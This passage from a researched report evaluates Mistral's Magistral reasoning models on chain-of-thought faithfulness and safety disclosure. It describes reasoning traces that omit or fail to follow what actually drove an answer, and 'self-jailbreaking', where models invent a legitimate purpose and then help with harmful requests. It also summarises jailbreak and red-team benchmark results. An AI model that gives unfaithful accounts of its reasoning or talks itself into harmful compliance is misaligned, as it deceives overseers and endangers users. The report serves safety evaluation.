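\text{RF}(o,o')=\mathbb{1}\big[\chi(o)=1\ \wedge\ \chi(o')=1\ \wedge\ \kappa(o,o')=1\big]
$$

Here o is the ordinary response and o′ is the response with the planted reasoning. The consistency term χ is 1 if all parts of a response support the same answer, or if the model openly identifies a flaw that justifies the change. The influence term κ is 1 if the planted reasoning changed either the conclusion of the model's trace or its final answer. A case counts as faithful only if it meets all three conditions.

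Magistral Small passed in 26.06% of cases, the lowest score of the 12 models. The highest was 73.29%, for Qwen3-32B.

| Task | Magistral Small (%) | All 12 models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.98 | 28.06 |
| Programming | 12.32 | 24.18 |
| Biomedical abstracts | 14.51 | 51.66 |
| Logic | 26.63 | 58.28 |
| Scientific tables | 42.70 | 57.92 |
| Legal questions | 45.35 | 70.17 |
| Reviewing papers | 46.72 | 58.03 |
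| Overall | 26.06 | 50.27 |

Under the formula, a model fails if it ignores the planted error and returns to its original conclusion and answer. Han and colleagues attribute 74.9% of Magistral's failures to this lack of influence. The result therefore does not mean that three quarters of Magistral's ordinary traces are misleading. Many users would welcome a model that resists bad reasoning, but such a model fails under the formula even if it openly points out the mistake. Han and colleagues do, however, include a self-correction among their examples of faithful responses.

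Other figures from the study are more useful for judging Mistral's claim. In the ordinary run, inconsistency caused only 4% of Magistral's failures, so contradictions like the one in the physics sample are probably uncommon when Small works on text questions. But when the planted reasoning had some influence, it changed the trace's conclusion without changing the final answer in 34.6% of cases, compared with 2% to 6% for the Qwen models and the models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Magistral's answers therefore seem to follow its written reasoning less closely than those of most models in the study.

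The test conditions may have affected the scores. Han and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, while Mistral recommends 0.7. They also applied a penalty for repeated text to every model outside the Qwen family, which makes the comparison with Qwen less even. Magistral's two lowest scores, in mathematics and programming, are also the least reliable, because a small group of human reviewers accepted only 15 of 20 planted arguments in mathematics and 13 of 20 in programming.

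The study also offers some evidence about Mistral's training method. In two other 7-billion-parameter models, adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered faithfulness, from 60.05% to 46.32% for MiMo and from 61.38% to 50.93% for Olmo 3. Han and colleagues think this happened because the rewards were mainly for format and correct answers, as Mistral's were. Magistral Small was also fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, so the explanation is plausible for it. It is less clearly relevant to Medium, which had no reasoning examples to imitate, because a version of MiMo trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 58.74%, almost the same as its base model. Han and colleagues did not test Medium.

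### What other models leave out of their traces

Young used a method closer to the loan example. He tested 12 open-weight models, none from Mistral, on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether it had acknowledged the hint in its trace.

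The models did so in 69.7% of such cases on average, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. They acknowledged the professor 53.9% of the time and the supposed earlier answer 35.5% of the time. These rates depend heavily on the method. Young's other way of classifying the traces gave an average of 82.6%. DeepSeek's R1 scored 74.8% here but 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints. The models vary too widely to predict a figure for Magistral.

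Neither study addresses the multilingual part of Mistral's promise. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) notes that earlier researchers had tested faithfulness almost only in English. A French or Arabic trace may be easier for its user to read, but Mistral offers no evidence that it is as faithful as an English one.

Young also compared the traces with the final answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, the traces mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answers in about 28.6%. If Magistral behaves similarly, a company that stores only the model's final answers would lose most of the evidence about what influenced them.

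## What the documents omit about safety, and what outsiders found

Neither the technical report nor the model card for Magistral Small includes any test for harmful behaviour or dangerous capabilities. A text search for "safety" finds nothing in either document.

| Topic | Technical report | Card for Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking | Nothing | Nothing |
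| Social bias | Nothing; "bias" refers only to statistical effects in training | Nothing |
| Testing by outsiders | Nothing | Nothing |
| Limits on misuse | Nothing | Nothing; the licence allows commercial and non-commercial use |
| Risks of open release | Nothing; the release of the weights appears in a list of contributions | Nothing; the only stated limit is weaker performance beyond 40,000 tokens |

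The announcement's promise about compliance concerned traceable reasoning, not safety. Mistral AI checked that reinforcement learning had not damaged Medium's function calling or instruction following, but neither score measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, and a model that follows instructions more reliably may also be more likely to follow harmful ones.

Mistral published no safety test results with the release, so a company choosing a model in June 2025 had no figures from Mistral on how Magistral handled harmful requests. Mistral may have run safety tests and kept the results private.

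### What other developers published

The technical report cites OpenAI's December 2024 system card for o1 as a source on long reasoning. Much of that card is about safety, including how often o1 refused forbidden requests, how well it withstood jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), and how much it could help with biological, chemical and cyber threats. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes also tested o1 before its release and published a joint report.

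DeepSeek is a closer comparison than OpenAI, which was a much larger company and kept o1's weights private. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, and Mistral compared Magistral with it. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 has no table of refusal rates. But DeepSeek describes a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness in both the reasoning trace and the answer, and reports that, as a side effect, R1 declined so many questions on a Chinese factual test that its score fell. Mistral disclosed less about safety than DeepSeek did, and describes no training stage aimed at harmlessness.

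### What Mistral had agreed to, and what the law required

Mistral was one of 16 companies that agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risks or reveal sensitive commercial information.

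The commitments define frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Mistral's own documentation described Magistral Medium as its "first frontier-class reasoning model", which makes it hard for Mistral to argue that the commitments did not cover Medium, even though it trailed the best models of June 2025.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts many open models from the first two duties. It also requires adversarial testing for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Mistral's report does not give the amount of computation used to train Magistral Medium, so readers cannot tell whether it exceeds that threshold.

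These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, less than eight weeks after the release, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Act therefore did not require Mistral to publish safety tests with Magistral. Even full compliance might not have made any results public, because developers give most of the required documentation to regulators and business customers.

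### Why reasoning training can weaken refusals

Magistral started from chat models, which may already have learned to refuse some harmful requests. Research on similar models gives reason to doubt that they still refused after the reasoning training.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared nine open models that had learned to reason from mathematics, science or programming problems with the models they came from. They sent each model 313 harmful requests, and GPT-5 graded the final answers from 1 to 5, using instructions from the two governments' test of o1. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, compared with between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models.

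Yong and Bach set a low threshold for harm. They counted every answer graded above 1, and a grade of 2 includes answers that are mostly unhelpful but contain one significant detail. The figures therefore overstate how often the models gave usable help. But Yong and Bach applied the same threshold to the original models, so the increase is real.

The reasoning models could still recognise harm, labelling 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked them to classify them. But in 20% to 60% of the cases where a model gave a harmful answer, its trace contained an excuse for helping, such as an assumption that the user had a legitimate purpose. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the user has done nothing to trick the model.

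They also tested whether the excuses affected the model. In 102 examples, they stopped the model after a sentence containing an excuse and made it rewrite the sentence until the excuse was gone. They compared the model's internal activity before and after each version. The original sentences shifted this activity towards compliance and away from recognising harm, while the rewritten ones had almost no effect.

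None of the nine models came from Mistral, so this evidence about Magistral is indirect, but the training methods are close enough to make it relevant. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, as Magistral Small did. The closest match for Magistral Medium is UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning on mathematics. Mistral removed the KL penalty, a training term that might have kept its models closer to their original behaviour.

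Yong and Bach reduced the problem in a 7-billion-parameter model by retraining it with only 50 safety examples added to its 1,000 reasoning examples. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on mathematics and science tests, although it still gave harmful answers to 19.7% of a tougher set of jailbreak prompts. Mistral included 10% general instructions in Small's fine-tuning but did not specify whether any of them taught refusal. If some did, Small may have kept more of its refusal behavior than the nine models in the study. Medium's reasoning training contained no comparable set of examples.

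Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a much smaller effect in a different comparison. Users of Alibaba's Qwen3 models can switch reasoning on or off, so the researchers could compare the two modes with identical weights. They used about 1,640 harmful requests, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers.

| Qwen3 model, parameters | Unsafe answers, reasoning off (%) | Unsafe answers, reasoning on (%) |
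|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7 | 40.8 |
| 4 billion | 16.4 | 18.9 |
| 8 billion | 18.3 | 20.0 |

The difference for the largest model narrowly missed statistical significance. The two results do not conflict, because this comparison isolates the effect of writing a trace, whereas Yong and Bach measured the whole effect of training.

When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful material in the traces, reasoning raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points. That measure suits Magistral because its users can see the trace and may read harmful instructions there even when the final answer is a refusal.

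Latif and colleagues' results for OLMo 3, a model family with published weights from each stage of training, show that reinforcement learning need not weaken refusals. On one set of requests, the reasoning version gave unsafe answers 12.2% of the time before its last round of reinforcement learning and 7.6% afterwards. The finished chat version was even safer, at 3.9%, but it was trained on different data. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the developer's training data and rewards, and Mistral's rewards did not include safety. Latif and colleagues did not test Magistral or any other Mistral chat model.

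### Tests of Magistral itself

Giskard, which sells security testing for AI systems, included both Magistral models in its Phare benchmark. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that they did worse than Mistral Small and Mistral Medium on "harmful misguidance". That test belongs to a group on whether a model gives dangerous advice or encourages unsafe behaviour, such as disordered eating or substance misuse.

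Giskard's *Methodology* reports about 1,500 private and 400 public test items in that group. Giskard used English, French and Spanish sources, and people reviewed every item. Giskard's *In-depth Analysis*, which covers more than 50 models, found that reasoning models were no safer overall than other models. They did clearly better on harmful misguidance, but Magistral was an exception.

This is the most direct evidence that Magistral was less cautious than Mistral's general models, but it is limited. Berenstein gives no scores or version numbers for the comparison. Giskard published the results on 16 December 2025, three months after Magistral 1.2, so it may not have tested the June models. The versions of Mistral Small and Medium in the comparison may also differ from those Mistral used to build Magistral. The result is what one would expect if reasoning training had weakened the models'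 caution, but it doesn't show by how much or rule out another cause.

Berenstein also describes all the tested models as relatively robust against producing harmful content, so a worse result is not necessarily alarming. Across the benchmark, models were more vulnerable to harmful misguidance in French and Spanish than in English, though the gap was narrowing. Anyone using Magistral for multilingual reasoning would need to test it in those languages too.

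The other direct test covers only a later version. Cisco, which sells AI security products, lists more than 100 models on its security leaderboard. The list includes Magistral Small 2509 (version 1.2), but not the June 2025 version of Small or any version of Medium. According to the news article *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs*, Magistral Small 2509 and another Mistral model, Ministral 3 14B, took the last two places.

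Cisco tests models with single hostile messages and with longer conversations. According to *Cisco LLM Security Leaderboard*, a post on a personal blog, Cisco weights the two kinds of test equally and adds no protective filters. The results therefore reflect how a downloaded copy of Magistral runs if its user adds nothing. A business that puts filters around the model might get much better results. The ranking also changes over time; the news article counted eight Anthropic models in the top ten, while the blog post counted seven.

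| Test | Magistral version | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giskard's Phare V2 | Small and Medium, versions not given | Worse than Mistral Small and Medium on harmful misguidance | No scores for the comparison |
| Cisco's leaderboard | Small 2509 (1.2) | One of the last two places | Later version, tested without filters |

Both results suggest the same conclusion, but neither gives a refusal rate for the models that Mistral released in June 2025. Researchers could still measure one for Small, whose weights remain available.

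### Other Mistral models, and ratings of the company

A month before Magistral's release, the security company Enkrypt AI published tests of two other Mistral models, Pixtral Large and Pixtral 12B, which accept images as well as text. *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (Davies, 2025) reports that the company used 500 prompts written for the tests. Enkrypt AI found Pixtral Large 60 times as likely as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce content about child sexual exploitation. It also found Mistral's models 18 to 40 times as likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

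Enkrypt AI sells protection against such failures, and ratios can be large when the safer models almost never fail. The results also cannot be assumed to hold for Magistral, which Mistral built on different models. They do show that Mistral had been publicly warned about its safeguards before it published Magistral without safety results.

Mistral told Davies it had a "zero tolerance policy on child safety" and would examine the findings in detail. It called red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) essential work, and said it was partnering on it with Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit. Thorn told Davies it was not working with Mistral on red teaming at the time, though the two were in discussions.

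OECD's *French AI Chatbot Mistral Amplifies State-Sponsored Disinformation* (2026) summarises a NewsGuard report on later tests of Le Chat. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that the chatbot repeated false claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns in more than half of the tests. The summary is AI-generated and does not link the result to Magistral.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, ranked Mistral last of nine companies in its Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Mistral replied that the index's framework does not suit its approach. The objection has some merit, since a company that releases open weights leaves many safeguards to the people who run its models. But a company can publish a refusal test for an open model just as it can for a closed one, and the test is arguably more useful for an open model because the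 people adding safeguards need to know where the model is weak. The index rates companies on their practices and what they disclose, so the low rank partly reflects the same lack of safety information found in the Magistral documents and is not separate evidence of how the models behave.

### What Mistral did later

Mistral listed no safety changes for Magistral Small 1.1, but its newer general models seem to refuse harmful requests more often. *Hannibal Mistral*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Ministral 8B, from December 2025, refused 77% of plainly worded harmful requests. Mistral Small 2603, from March 2026, and Magistral Medium's replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, from May 2026, refused 93% to 97%, in line with competitors. It also reports that the newer models remained weaker than their competitors in role-play, so the improvement covers ordinary requests better than deliberate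 attacks.

Mistral has also released a separate safety tool, Shieldstral, which it describes as a classifier with 3 billion parameters that checks text, images or both. A developer writes a policy in ordinary language, such as a ban on medical dosing advice, and Shieldstral returns the probability that a piece of content matches it. The developer can then set the probability at which the software blocks content, and can change the policy without retraining the classifier.

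Shieldstral can check a user's question, a model's response or the two together, so someone running Magistral Small could use it to screen requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. The reasoning trace would also need screening if users can see it. Mistral AI says Shieldstral runs on one graphics processor with 16 GB of memory and matches or beats open classifiers up to seven times its size. Those results measure how well Shieldstral recognises unsafe content, not how often Magistral produces it. Anyone who downloads Magistral Small can also run it without the filter.
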